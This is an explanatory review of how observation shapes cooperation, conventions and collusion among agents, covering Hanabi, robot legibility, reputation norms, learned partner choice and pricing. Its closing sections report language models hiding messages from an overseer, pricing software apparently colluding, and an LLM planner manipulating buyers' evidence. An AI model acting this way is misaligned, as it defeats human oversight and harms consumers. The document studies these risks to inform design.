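People seem to use much more than the literal content of hints. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calculates how often a player's cards should fail given only the literal hints and visible cards, then subtracts how often they do fail. If hints leave eight equally likely identities for a card and three are playable, the card has a 5/8 (62.5%) chance of failing. If such cards fail only 30% of the time, the gap is 32.5 percentage points.

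The gap was 26.2 points for human pairs and 16.4 points for people with AI partners. Across five levels of off-belief agents, the gap rose from 1.6 to 21.7 points. On the same turns in human pairs, the card people chose failed 5.3% of the time, while the card that looked safest on literal evidence would have failed 15.6% of the time.

These figures do not prove that the players shared a convention, since a partner that tends to hint playable cards also produces a gap. The human pairs came from a website whose community publishes conventions, so these players probably use conventions more than casual players do. Pairs of rule-based AI agents had a gap of −0.6, but most of their plays were certain to succeed on literal evidence alone, which left little room for a gap.

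People also develop conventions with a particular partner over repeated interactions. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compares people with multimodal language models in games where one player describes something for the other to identify. Human pairs shorten their descriptions and increasingly reuse words they have settled on. Model pairs also succeed, but their effort stays the same throughout, and their words overlap about as much as those of artificially constructed pairs with no shared history. Such agents can communicate well without learning what a particular partner will understand.

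### Predictable and legible robots

People expect movements to serve a purpose, so a robot can show a person where it is going without a prearranged signal. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish *predictable* movement, which matches what someone who knows the goal would expect, from *legible* movement, which helps someone who does not know the goal to infer it quickly. Their experiments supported the prediction that the two can conflict.

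For example, suppose a robot is reaching for one of two cups. Both are 40 centimetres ahead of its hand, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 centimetres to the right. An observer initially thinks each cup is equally likely to be the target and assumes that each extra centimetre of travel makes a path e (about 2.7) times less likely, a simple form of the inverse planning described earlier. If the hand heads straight for the right-hand cup, the observer will think that cup is 83% likely to be the target once the hand has moved 10 centimetres forward. If the hand instead swings out to 8 centimetres right of its starting point over the same forward distance, the observer will think the right-hand cup is 99% likely, although the whole path is only 1.6 centimetres longer.

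Robohub's *planning robot motions that humans can relate to* illustrates the same idea with a robot that exaggerates its reach to the right to show that its goal is the right-hand object. Strouse and colleagues' Alice learned to do something similar when she was rewarded during training for revealing her goal.

Exaggeration helps only up to a point. If the hand swung 30 centimetres to the right, the calculation would favour the right-hand cup even more strongly, because it compares only two goals. But the path would be 26 centimetres longer than necessary, so a person might suspect a third goal or a fault. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limit how surprising the movement can become. In studies with novices, legibility increased significantly within this limit. Beyond it, the movement became confusing and people were significantly less confident that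 they knew the robot's intent.

Results from a physical collaboration task in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) suggest that predictable and legible motion improves performance and makes people more comfortable with the robot and more willing to trust it.

### Doing a task and showing it

A person who is teaching may also do a task less efficiently than they could. Suppose a household robot watches someone cross a room. A rug beside the shortest route is equally likely to be off limits, allowed or worth visiting. Someone who isn't teaching steps on it mainly if it is worth visiting. A teacher may step on it once to show that it is allowed, or go back to it repeatedly to show that it is worth visiting. The table gives illustrative probabilities for two of these actions.

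| Action | If off limits | If allowed | If worth visiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walker steps on the rug once | 1% | 5% | 90% |
| Teacher steps on the rug once | 1% | 80% | 20% |
| Ordinary walker stays off the rug | 99% | 95% | 10% |
| Teacher stays off the rug | 99% | 20% | 0% |

Suppose a teacher steps on a rug once to show that this is allowed. A robot that recognises the step as a lesson will assign a 79% probability to the rug being merely allowed. A robot that assumes the teacher is just walking somewhere will assign a 94% probability to the rug being worth visiting, because it has no other good explanation for the detour. It may then go out of its way to visit the rug too.

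The reverse mistake, treating an ordinary walk as a lesson, makes the robot too cautious. If someone who is only taking the shortest route stays off the rug, the robot should assign a 49% probability to the rug being off limits and 47% to it being allowed. If the robot treats the walk as a lesson, it will assign an 83% probability to the rug being off limits, because a teacher would probably have stepped on an allowed rug.

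A robot that assigns equal probability to a person teaching or simply doing the task would remain unsure after seeing them step on the rug once, with a 56% probability that the rug is worth visiting and 43% that it is merely allowed. Knowing whether the person means to teach would help the robot more than a more precise record of the person's path. Inverse reinforcement learning that treats every demonstration as an efficient attempt to earn reward would wrongly infer that the rug is worth visiting whenever a helpful teacher takes a detour across it to show that it is allowed.

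Hanabi players may make a version of the second mistake when they take an ordinary hint for an instruction to play. Fukushima and colleagues analysed games between people and three AI partners. Two chose hints by reasoning about intent, while the third, Outer, gave informative hints without doing so. People took similar risks with all three. If hints were taken literally, the cards they played had an average 38% to 41% chance of failing. But 34.4% of the cards they played with Outer failed, compared with 14.4% with the partner they did best with. Two people made 53% of the human plays, but the contrast with Outer also appeared when the researchers compared the same people's games with different partners.

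## How observation supports cooperation and collusion

Hanabi players share a single score, so no player gains by withholding help. Most agents have goals that only partly overlap, and each may do best by accepting help and giving none. The standard model is the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, both earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns nothing. Defecting earns a player 1 point more whatever the other does, so in a single game between strangers both should defect.

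Cooperation can pay if the players meet again and remember what happened. *Tit-for-tat* is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then repeats its partner's last move. Against it, a player can earn 3 in every round by cooperating, or 4 once and then 1 in every later round by always defecting. If w is the probability of another round, cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − w) ≥ 4 + w/(1 − w),

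which means that w must be at least one third. This is *direct reciprocity*, and each player needs to observe only its own partner. It becomes harder to sustain in larger groups, as *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* explains, because players have to remember every previous partner and may misread what some of them did.

### Reputation

*Indirect reciprocity* lets an agent benefit from helping someone it will never meet again, because others who know about the help are more likely to help it later. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) models this with random pairs of donors and recipients. A donor can give up c to provide the recipient with a benefit b. Each player's image score rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when it refuses, and donors help only recipients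 whose score is high enough.

They showed that cooperation requires

q > c/b,

where q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score. A simplified argument shows why. Suppose that donors help everyone except those they know to be unhelpful, and that each player is a donor as often as a recipient. A player that stops helping saves c each time it is the donor, but loses b with probability q each time it is the recipient. If c is 1 and b is 3, it loses more than it saves when q is above one third. At a q of 50%, it gives up 1.5 to save 1. At 25%, it gives up only 0.75, so refusing pays.

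In one of Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, 100 players averaged only 2.5 interactions each per generation, and more successful players left more offspring. After 166 generations, every player used the same rule, helping anyone whose score was zero or higher. When they added mutation, however, cooperation rose and fell in endless cycles. While there are no defectors, players that help everyone do as well as discriminating players, so they can spread by chance. Defectors can then exploit them. The condition on q is necessary for cooperation but does not make it permanent.

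Image scoring can also discourage players from refusing to help known defectors, because they lose a point just as they would for refusing a helpful player. Later models let observers consider the context. Under the norm called *simple standing*, refusing to help a recipient with a bad reputation does not harm the donor's reputation. *Stern judging* is stricter and gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps such a recipient. Theorists have identified eight such norms, the "leading eight", that can sustain cooperation if everyone agrees about who is good.

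### When observers disagree

When observers judge an action partly by the recipient's reputation, each agent's reputation depends on those of others. Suppose two observers watch a donor refuse to help a recipient. One thinks the recipient is good and the other thinks the recipient is bad, perhaps because the second misread something the recipient did earlier. Under stern judging, the first observer now considers the donor bad and the second considers the donor good. The observers now disagree about two agents instead of one, even though they saw the same refusal and applied the same norm.

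A short calculation shows where this leads. Let d be the probability that two observers disagree about an agent, and e the probability that exactly one of them misreads an action. Under stern judging, they will disagree about the donor if they already disagree about the recipient or if one misreads the action, but the two differences cancel if both occur. Their disagreement therefore changes to

d′ = d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e.

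If each observer misreads 5% of actions, e is 9.5%. Starting from full agreement, the observers disagree about 44% of agents after each agent has been judged ten times, and d eventually settles at 50%. At that level, knowing one observer's opinion doesn't help predict the other's. Any error rate above zero leads to the same level, though d takes longer to reach it when the rate is lower.

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested all eight norms in simulations where each player kept its own record of who was good. Helping gave the recipient five times what the donor gave up. Each player saw 90% of the others' interactions and misread 5% of those it saw. Observation was therefore far more frequent than Nowak and Sigmund's condition requires, which is only that q exceed 20%. Each norm competed with players that always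 helped and players that never did, and players tended to copy those who earned more.

| Norm | Share of the time that players used it | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent standing | 89.1% | It recovers slowly from disagreements |
| Judging | 50.0% | Everyone gets a bad reputation, so nobody helps |
| L1 (no common name) | 30.0% | Players that always help displace it, and defectors follow |
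| Staying | 24.4% | The same |
| Simple standing | 0.5% | Defectors gain good reputations by refusing one another |
| Stern judging | 0.0% | Reputations become random |

The two remaining norms also lasted for 0.5% of the time or less. Consistent standing did better partly because it closes the loophole in simple standing. Under consistent standing, when two players with bad reputations meet, the donor has to help to regain a good one, so defectors cannot restore their reputations by refusing to help one another. But even when every player used consistent standing and saw every interaction, the population cooperated less than 70% of the time once the error rate exceeded 5%.

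These simulations isolate the effect of private errors, because shared errors do much less damage. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) characterises the norms that remain stable when assessment is public. These include the leading eight, even when assessments or actions are subject to error. If everyone wrongly believes that a helpful agent is bad, that agent suffers, but those who refuse to help it do not get a bad reputation for doing so.

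### Ways to restore agreement

The players in these simulations never compared opinions. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that norms that fail under private information may sustain full cooperation if people share and discuss what they know. They cite experiments in which gossip changed people's beliefs even when everyone had seen the same events. But gossip can be false, and *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* points out that it supports cooperation only if it contains real information. The paper considers cross-checking as a safeguard.

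An institution can instead broadcast a single verdict. According to *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, communities have long built institutions for this purpose, and people now rely on similar scores in online commerce. Somebody has to pay for the assessing and broadcasting, but each member would prefer that others did. *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators* calls those who don't pay second-order free-riders. Public monitoring therefore solves one cooperation problem but creates another, which may be easier to solve, for instance by charging a fee for using the service.

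Other proposals keep judgements private but make them less sensitive to single errors. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing the labels "good" and "bad" with a quantitative assessment. On a scale from 0 to 10, an observer that misreads one action may lower an agent's score from 8 to 7 and still help it, whereas with two labels the same mistake would change the agent from "good" to "bad" and the observer would stop helping it.

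A shared record would not remove every disagreement, because people may draw different conclusions from it. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* notes that standard models give everyone the same norm, despite experimental evidence that norms vary between people. Language-model agents could also interpret the same log differently. In Hayler and colleagues' animal game, some of these agents gave opposite meanings to the same light.

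### Choosing partners with little information

Agents that can choose their partners can also deal with defectors by avoiding them. Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, using reinforcement-learning agents that play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given above. In each round, every agent picks a partner, which cannot refuse, and the pair plays one game. Each agent remembers only the last action it knows each other agent took. It uses these records to pick a partner and to decide how to play, and learns to make both decisions from its own rewards.

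In earlier experiments, every agent knew what each potential partner had last done. When Leung and colleagues restricted agents to their own experience, fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. The share rose above 40% when both the agent that chose and the agent it chose learned from the encounter which partners to pick. But exploitation was still the most common result.

They then added one randomly chosen observer to each game. With 30 agents there are 30 games in a round, so on average an agent plays in two, watches one and knows nothing about the other 27. This was enough for mutual cooperation to exceed 90% of games, averaged over 20 simulations. For the first 12,500 episodes, cooperation was about as common as exploitation, and it became dominant only after tit-for-tat agents had started to multiply.

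The observations seem to have helped by making agents less dependent on old partners. Agents with only their own experience selected an average of 1.5 different partners per episode, compared with 4.26 for agents in the version with observers, and they did worse when a familiar partner changed its behaviour. Tit-for-tat players were also chosen more often with observers, which kept them active, and their retaliation lowered defectors' earnings.

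The agents record actions without judging them in context. An observer that missed an agent's latest move may have a different record of that agent from an observer that saw it, but the difference does not affect how either records anyone else. This is probably why so little observation was enough here, while frequent observation failed in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations. The method shares a known flaw of image scoring, which is that an observer that sees a tit-for-tat player punish a defector records the punishment as a defection. Partner choice should make this less common, since a player that can avoid defectors seldom has to punish them.

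The simulated observers also never misread an action, so the experiment shows that cooperation can survive missing information but does not test whether it can survive false information. Cooperation fell to about 85% in a population of 50, and adding a second observer to each game brought it back above 90%. Cooperation stayed below 80% when agents learned faster or experimented more, because more of them then cooperated unconditionally and defectors could exploit them.

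### Learning what the group punishes

Agents can learn from how others react to behavior as well as from the behavior itself. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) described agents that shared a record of every punishment and every time an agent could have punished another but did not. Each agent trained a classifier on this record to predict what the group would punish. The agent then received a small internal reward for punishing when the classifier predicted disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for punishing when the classifier did not.

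In one game, the agents grew red, green and blue berries. Each colour grew faster the larger its share of the field, so everyone could eat more if they all planted the same colour. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half got twice as much from green. All of them earned more by eating than by planting. An agent took on the colour it had last planted and turned grey after eating, so others could tell what it had been doing even if they hadn't watched it. Agents could punish one another with a beam that froze its target, and a second hit soon afterwards took away 10 points.

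Groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one colour and earned more in total. They didn't punish less than ordinary learners, so the gain must have come from whom they punished. But in some runs, agents happened to plant blue early on and punished those who did not plant at all. The classifiers learned this pattern, and the group settled on the colour that nobody preferred. The agents converged on one another's reactions, much as a herd converges on choices, and the public record sustained both their agreement and their mistake.

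Public observation made the norm easier to learn. In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, agents that learned only from punishments they saw themselves did better than agents without a classifier but worse than those with the full record. The classifier also had to stop learning at a fixed point. Otherwise, earnings rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that an effective norm leaves few violations to learn from, so the classifier loses its ability to recognise them. Stopping its learning prevents this, but also prevents it from learning a better norm later.

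### Caring about outcomes an agent cannot see

Another approach gives each agent a preference about how others fare. Such preferences have made reinforcement-learning agents more cooperative, but existing methods often let each agent read the others' rewards, which real agents made by different companies would have no reason to disclose. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) remove this access. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the same model to another agent's experience to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place.

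Their simplest test is a game called Escape Room. In the five-agent version, three agents must pull a lever together, losing 1 point each, to open a door that earns the other two 10 points each. The best possible total is therefore 17. Ordinary learners never pulled the lever and earned nothing. The best agents with estimated rewards reached 17, as did agents that could read the true rewards.

The group's total does not show who did the unpleasant job. The same agents pulled the lever in every episode, while the same others left through the door. Agents given a running record of who had been ahead in earlier episodes shared the job, but the group earned only about a quarter of the best total. The record did not show whose turn it was now.

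A public-goods game called Clean Up shows a similar conflict between output and fairness. Five agents earn points by eating apples, which stop growing unless somebody cleans a river for no reward. The most productive group could see the true rewards and ate about 1,530 apples, but its poorest member earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Agents that estimated rewards and were averse to inequality produced about 12% less, but split the cleaning and the apples roughly equally. They also did better than equally averse agents that saw the true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this to a term that estimates future earnings. Without it, an agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, although the cleaner will soon have apples too.

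In the third game, where agents must leave apples uneaten so that more will grow, agents with access to true rewards still earned the highest total. The agents that could not observe others' rewards did receive the other agents' observations and actions during training. In the main experiments, every agent also saw the whole map. When the agents saw only a window around themselves, cooperation among the inequality-averse agents collapsed, though a method that used the estimates to weight policy updates kept working. The results therefore show that agents can cooperate without one kind of private information, each other's rewards, provided that they have a great deal of other information.

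### The same mechanism between sellers

Two competing sellers face a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both keep their prices high, they share a large profit, but each can take the other's customers by charging slightly less. Suppose each earns 1 per period at the high price, and an undercutter earns almost 2 per period until its rival notices, after which both cut their prices to cost and earn nothing. A discount factor δ of 0.9 means that a profit in the next period is worth 90% of the same profit now.

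Keeping the price high forever is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10. If the rival takes k periods to notice, undercutting is worth 2(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ). The high price therefore holds only if

δᵏ ≥ 1/2.

Undercutting for six periods is worth 9.4, less than the 10 from keeping the price high, but undercutting for seven is worth 10.4. The rival must therefore notice within six periods to deter undercutting.

Two sellers can collude without exchanging messages or promises. Each needs to see the other's price and expect retaliation for undercutting it, much as a tit-for-tat player sees the other's moves and expects retaliation for defecting. Unlike the tit-for-tat players, the sellers gain at their customers' expense. Published prices let buyers find the cheapest seller, but they also let sellers detect undercutting.

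More sellers make collusion harder. With n sellers, an undercutter multiplies its profit by n, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. To sustain collusion, three sellers must notice undercutting within three periods, and four or five must notice within two. With more than ten, undercutting pays even if the others respond in the next period.

Faster observation can reverse this. If the discount factor for a month is 0.9, the factor for a day is about 0.9965. If sellers check prices daily and respond the next day, as many as 285 of them could then satisfy the condition. Price fixing among 285 sellers is still implausible. The condition covers only whether cheating is worthwhile once everyone charges the high price, not how sellers would arrive at that price.

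Observation doesn't have to be reliable either. If a rival has a fixed probability p of noticing undercutting in each period, two sellers can sustain collusion when p ≥ (1 − δ)/δ, which is one in nine when δ is 0.9. At that probability, an undercutter would probably go unnoticed in any given period, but the risk of being caught early and losing all later profits would still deter it. Making prices somewhat harder to monitor may therefore do little to stop two patient sellers from colluding.

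False alarms are a greater problem for colluders. Suppose each of two sellers sees only its own sales, and that in one period in ten neither gets any customers. A seller with no customers then can't tell whether demand has failed or its rival has cheated. If both sellers start a permanent price war after any period without sales, collusion is worth about 4.7 to each of them, compared with 9 if they could see each other's prices. A two-period price war is long enough to deter cheating and raises the value to 7.7. The shorter punishment limits the damage from false alarms, much as a forgiving norm can when an action is misread.

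Software that learns from its own profits could in principle acquire this behaviour. Leung and colleagues' agents started with no rule about retaliation and learned to use tit-for-tat because it earned more. Their payoffs would fit a pricing game if "cooperate" meant keeping the price high. But those agents chose whom to play with, and a seller normally cannot choose its competitors. They also needed thousands of episodes to learn. Their success makes learned collusion plausible, but it does not show that pricing programs in a real market would learn to collude.

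Training agents to be considerate could make collusion easier. If each seller's program values its rival's profit at half its own, the high price is worth 1.5 per period to each program instead of 1, while undercutting is still worth 2. The condition relaxes to δᵏ ≥ 1/4, which gives the sellers 13 periods to notice an undercutter instead of six. If each program values both profits equally, it gains nothing by undercutting, even if nobody would ever notice. The social preferences that led agents to pull the lever in Escape Room count only the agents in the game, which usually don't include a market's customers.

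## Deciding which agents see what

Sellers have less reason to undercut one another when they can see one another's prices. Similarly, agents have less reason to look for discoveries of their own if they can see what others find. Suppose two agents could use a new tool that has a 20% chance of working. If it works, it adds 10 to each agent's payoff. Testing it takes 1 from the tester's payoff, and one test shows both agents whether it works.

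An agent that tests the tool earns 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 on average, whatever the other agent does. An agent that waits earns an average of 2 if the other tests and nothing otherwise, so each wants the other to test. If they cannot agree on who will, in equilibrium each tests with probability one half, because waiting then also earns 1 on average. A quarter of the time neither tests the tool, and another quarter of the time both do, which wastes a test.

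If running the test takes 3 off the tester's payoff, the tester loses 1 on average, so neither agent runs it. But a test would bring the pair 4 before that deduction, so together they would gain 1.

The test is less likely to be run when more agents can observe one another. With n agents and a cost of 1, the chance that nobody runs it is (1/2)^(n/(n−1)), which is 25% for two agents and 46% for ten. As in Rogers' paradox, each agent still earns 1 on average, the same as if it could see nobody and ran the test itself.

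Economists call longer versions of this problem *strategic experimentation*. Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris published on it in 1999, and Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps in 2005. To extend the example to repeated tests, suppose the tool has a 40% chance of being useful, but a test of a useful tool succeeds only half the time. The first test has a 20% chance of success, as before. After two failures, the chance that the tool is useful has fallen to 14%, so a third test would succeed 7% of the time. That test costs 1 and is worth 0.71 to the tester and 1.43 to the pair, so an agent acting for itself stops after two failures even though the pair would gain from a third test.

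An operator that runs both agents can tell one of them to do the first test. In the original example, this raises their total earnings from 2 to 3. When agents have different owners, a designer has to change what they see or what they earn.

### Judging alone, then looking

A cascade wastes evidence that agents already have, unlike free-riding, which leaves evidence ungathered. The diners' queue shows how much of that evidence a designer can recover by controlling when choices become visible. In the table, private tips are right 70% of the time. In the last row, a first group chooses without seeing anyone else's choice, and everyone after it follows the group's majority.

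| What diners see | Expected mistakes among 100 diners | Expected mistakes among 1,000 diners |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier choices | 16 | 156 |
| No earlier choices | 30 | 300 |
| Nothing for the first 19 (of 100) or 41 (of 1,000), then that group's majority | 8 | 16 |

Those group sizes are roughly optimal for each queue. The group that judges alone can therefore be a small share of a large population, although its members make most of the remaining mistakes. Hiding choices from everyone is the worst policy here, because a cascade is still right more often than a single tip.

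The same caution applies to hiding popularity counts. In the song experiment, counts shifted language models away from their independent choices. Hiding the counts would prevent this, but it would also remove useful information when a count reflects evidence that an agent lacks. A designer could instead withhold the count until enough agents have chosen.

Software can easily make each agent answer independently first by hiding its peers' answers until it has submitted its own. But the system then has to count those first answers. Hussain and Nielbo's models often abandoned correct first answers, so collecting only the revised ones would lose much of the benefit.

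A cruder method is to show each agent a random part of what others do, such as the 30% that worked well for Salge and Polani's treasure hunters. Delaying the information can also protect independent judgement, but the information may become outdated. If the environment has a 10% chance of changing in each period, a choice that was right has a 90% chance of still being right after one period and a 59% chance after five.

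Delay also weakens free-riding. If the tool is worth only half as much to an agent that waits for news of the other's test, waiting earns at most 1 and both agents will run the test. Each still earns only 1, because they duplicate the work. The delay is useful if people outside the pair need the discovery, but it doesn't benefit the pair.

### Showing outcomes and evidence

Visible outcomes can break a wrong cascade and help later agents choose well. But if a designer publishes every test result, each agent has a reason to free-ride by leaving the testing to others. Publishing results therefore works best when someone has assigned or paid for the tests.

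Agents may also degrade evidence as they pass it on. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles eight times in different styles. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about each article. Its share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60%. The model is old, and some of the styles, such as a humorous one, lend themselves to dropping details, so the size of the loss may not apply to current agents. In any case, an agent can easily remedy this by passing on the original document along with its summary.

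Competing agents have a reason to keep evidence to themselves, but they may share it if they can prove what they know. Suppose used cars are equally likely to be worth any whole number of thousands from 1 to 10, and each seller can prove its car's value at no cost. If buyers assume that a silent seller has an average car, worth 5.5, every seller with a car worth 6 or more will show proof. Buyers then realise that silent sellers have cars worth 5 or less, so the average falls to 3 and sellers with cars worth 4 or 5 show proof as well. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues until the only sellers left are those with cars worth 1, who gain nothing by showing proof.

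Hammond and colleagues present unravelling as a way to overcome inefficiencies caused by private information, but it also reduces privacy. If an agent could prove at no cost that its user is healthy, an insurer would take its silence as a sign of illness, so making disclosure voluntary would not protect the user. Hammond and colleagues also describe a more careful arrangement, proposed by DiGiovanni and Clifton, in which an agent reveals information only with a guarantee that doing so will not leave it worse off. An AI system might also be able to commit credibly to erasing what it has learned, which people cannot do.

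### Mixing models

Asking agents to judge alone does little if they all make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the average of N agents' estimates is as accurate as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 copies of one model are worth about two independent agents. Suppose a designer uses five models with 20 copies each. If the models' errors are unrelated to one another, the group is worth 9.5 independent agents. If errors have a correlation of 0.2 across models, it is worth only 3.8.

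The less favourable figure may be more realistic. Hammond and colleagues point out that the expense of training keeps the number of leading models small, that these models' training data overlap heavily, and that models may come to learn from one another's output. A designer should therefore measure how often two models fail on the same questions before treating them as independent, even if they come from different developers.

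Giving agents different models may also make collusion harder. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument that an agent facing a close copy of itself should cooperate even in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, because the copy will probably make the same choice. Two sellers running the same model could use this reasoning to keep prices high without seeing each other's prices. But agents with different models also have more trouble cooperating when cooperation is wanted, as the mixed pairs did in the animal game.

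### Paying for exploration

Payment can make the test that cost 3 worthwhile for the tester. The tester loses 1 on average, so it will run the test for any payment above 1. The other agent gains 2 from the test, so it still benefits if it pays less than 2. But if the test costs only 1, a bonus of 1 for everyone who tests makes both agents test every time. To avoid this duplication, the payment should go to one named agent.

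Whoever pays for tests has to be able to see them. Otherwise, an agent could claim the money and report a failure without trying anything. A prize for success avoids this problem, as long as the payer can check the result. With a 20% chance of success, the prize has to exceed 5, which is the same average payment as before. But the tester now loses 3 four times out of five, and a small firm may be unable to bear those losses even if testing is profitable on average.

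### Paying for better evidence

A designer can also spend money to make agents' private evidence more reliable. *Observational Learning with a Budget* (Wu, Poojary and Berry, 2025) shows that a small improvement can leave a group worse off. In its model, an item is equally likely to be good or bad, and each buyer gets a tip that is either high or low. If the tip is high 70% of the time when the item is good, and low 70% of the time when it is bad, the group ends up in a correct cascade 84.5% of the time.

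Suppose a planner makes bad items slightly easier to recognise, so that they produce a low tip 71% of the time. According to the paper's formula, the chance of a correct cascade falls to about 76%. False high tips are now rarer, so a high tip is slightly stronger evidence than a low one. If the first buyer buys, a second buyer with a low tip now buys too, because the evidence is no longer evenly balanced. A single purchase is enough to start a cascade, where it previously took a lead of two.

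Splitting the money evenly avoids the problem. If the planner has 10 percentage points to distribute, raising both figures to 75% produces a correct cascade 90% of the time. Raising only one of them to 80% produces a correct cascade 82% of the time, which is less often than with no spending.

Wu and colleagues prove that, if the budget is too small to make either kind of tip perfect, the best plan is always either to make both kinds equally accurate or to spend everything on the kind that is already more accurate. Suppose the accuracies start at 60% and 80%, which gives a correct cascade 78% of the time. A budget of ten percentage points is too small to make them equal. Spending it on the less accurate kind raises the chance of a correct cascade to 82%, but spending it on the more accurate kind raises it to 86%.

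The proof assumes buyers who reason perfectly and know both figures exactly. The sudden drop between 70% and 71% depends on this, since a buyer who treated the two as equal would keep using a contrary tip. The practical lesson is to check how an improvement affects the whole sequence of choices, not only the accuracy of each person's evidence.

### A planner that adjusts the evidence as it goes

Wu and colleagues' planner allocates its budget once, whereas the planner in Arghal and colleagues' model sets the precision of each agent's evidence in turn, after seeing what earlier agents chose. This second planner doesn't know the right answer either, and it cannot lie or hide the precision.

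An altruistic planner wants agents to choose correctly and has to pay to make their evidence more precise than normal. Under its best policy, it buys perfect evidence when public opinion is close to even, if it can afford to, and buys nothing when opinion is strong enough. In between, it may buy the least precise evidence that an agent would still act on, so that later agents can learn from the agent's choice. For example, if opinion gives one option a 90% chance of being better, the planner would buy evidence that is right 90% of the time.

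A planner that ignores later agents stops providing evidence too soon. Suppose an agent loses 1 by making a mistake and the planner loses 0.2 by providing perfect evidence. A short-sighted planner will provide it only if opinion is between 20% and 80%, so it won't intervene in the diners' cascade, where opinion is at 84%. But if the diners know that one of them had perfect evidence, everyone after that diner will choose correctly too. A planner that gives each diner's mistake 90% of the weight of the previous diner's should keep providing evidence until opinion reaches at least 98%.

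A biased planner wants agents to choose a particular option whether or not it is better. Raising or lowering the precision of agents' evidence costs the planner money. The table shows its best policy when that evidence is normally right 70% of the time. The exact boundaries of some rows depend on the cost of changing precision.

| Public belief that the planner's option is better | What the planner does to the next agent's evidence |
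|---|---|
| Very low | Nothing, because winning agents over would cost too much |
| Low, up to 30% | May sharpen it, as a last attempt to get a favourable result that agents will act on |
| 30% to 50% | May blur it, but keeps it precise enough to act on |
| Just above 50% | Keeps it precise enough to act on, and may sharpen it |
| Approaching 70% | Blurs it until agents ignore it and follow the crowd |
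| Above 70% | Nothing, because agents already ignore it |

Arghal and colleagues also ran the model with language models in every role. One, the planner, chose the precision, another wrote messages about a car at that precision, and others decided whether to buy. For most levels of public belief, the planner's choice was within 10% of the theoretical optimum. When the car was bad and the planner wanted sales, the planner cut the buyers' welfare by 40 to 50% compared with leaving their evidence alone.

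The planner had this effect when its interests conflicted with the buyers'. If the car had been good, the same planner could have helped them. The buyers were also language models, and they overreacted to messages that contradicted their beliefs, which made them harder to lock into a cascade than perfect reasoners. Arghal and colleagues interpret the planner's gradual reduction in spending as an adaptation to this overreaction. The reduction may partly reflect language models' tendency to avoid extreme values when choosing from a scale, which the paper also mentions.

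The result still matters for regulation, because the planner met most of the conditions that a transparency rule might impose. Requiring a recommendation service to publish the reliability of its evidence would not have stopped the planner. A regulator would also need to monitor how that reliability changes as public opinion shifts.

### When one audience's gain is another's loss

Reputation requires agents to see how others have behaved, but the same information lets sellers catch undercutting and collude. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which began to adopt price-setting software widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two sellers and by 9% across markets with competition. They think this strongly suggests that the programs learned to collude. The larger effect with two sellers fits that explanation, though software that estimated demand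 better could also raise margins.

A designer could try to show prices to buyers and hide them from rival sellers, but a seller can pose as a buyer. A designer could also change the smallest permitted price step. Hammond and colleagues give inconsistent advice on this, recommending a larger step in one passage and a smaller one in another, and citing the same study for both.

Agents can also use visible actions to mislead observers. In *spoofing*, a trader places orders to mislead others about supply or demand. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Wang and Wellman in which spoofers adapted their strategies to evade each improved detector, but these changes made the spoofing less effective at misleading other traders. Monitoring can therefore help even when it fails to catch the offender.

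An overseer that can read agents' messages may still miss some of what they communicate. In a 2024 experiment by Motwani and others (also described by Hammond and colleagues), GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. The success rate rose when the two communicating models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. These models are long out of date, so the figure is weak evidence about current systems, but the result is a good reason for an overseer to check what agents do as well as what they write.

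Privacy is a reason to limit this monitoring, and privacy losses add up across systems. *Differential privacy* limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output a system might produce. With a limit of ε, including that person's data can multiply the probability by at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1, this factor is about 1.11, which reveals very little. But if ten systems each use the person's data under that limit, the combined factor can reach e¹, or about 2.7, so the person can lose much of the protection even though every system stays within its limit.

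Hiding everything would leave users without a remedy when something goes wrong. Hammond and colleagues identify two legal difficulties. It may be unclear whether the developer or the user of a single agent is liable, particularly if neither could reasonably have expected the harm. When several agents contribute, a court also has to divide responsibility among them. A record of who did what would help with the second problem, but it would also reveal private information about users. For example, a log of the union registration in *AgentTell* would reveal the user's membership even if it contained none of the user's messages.

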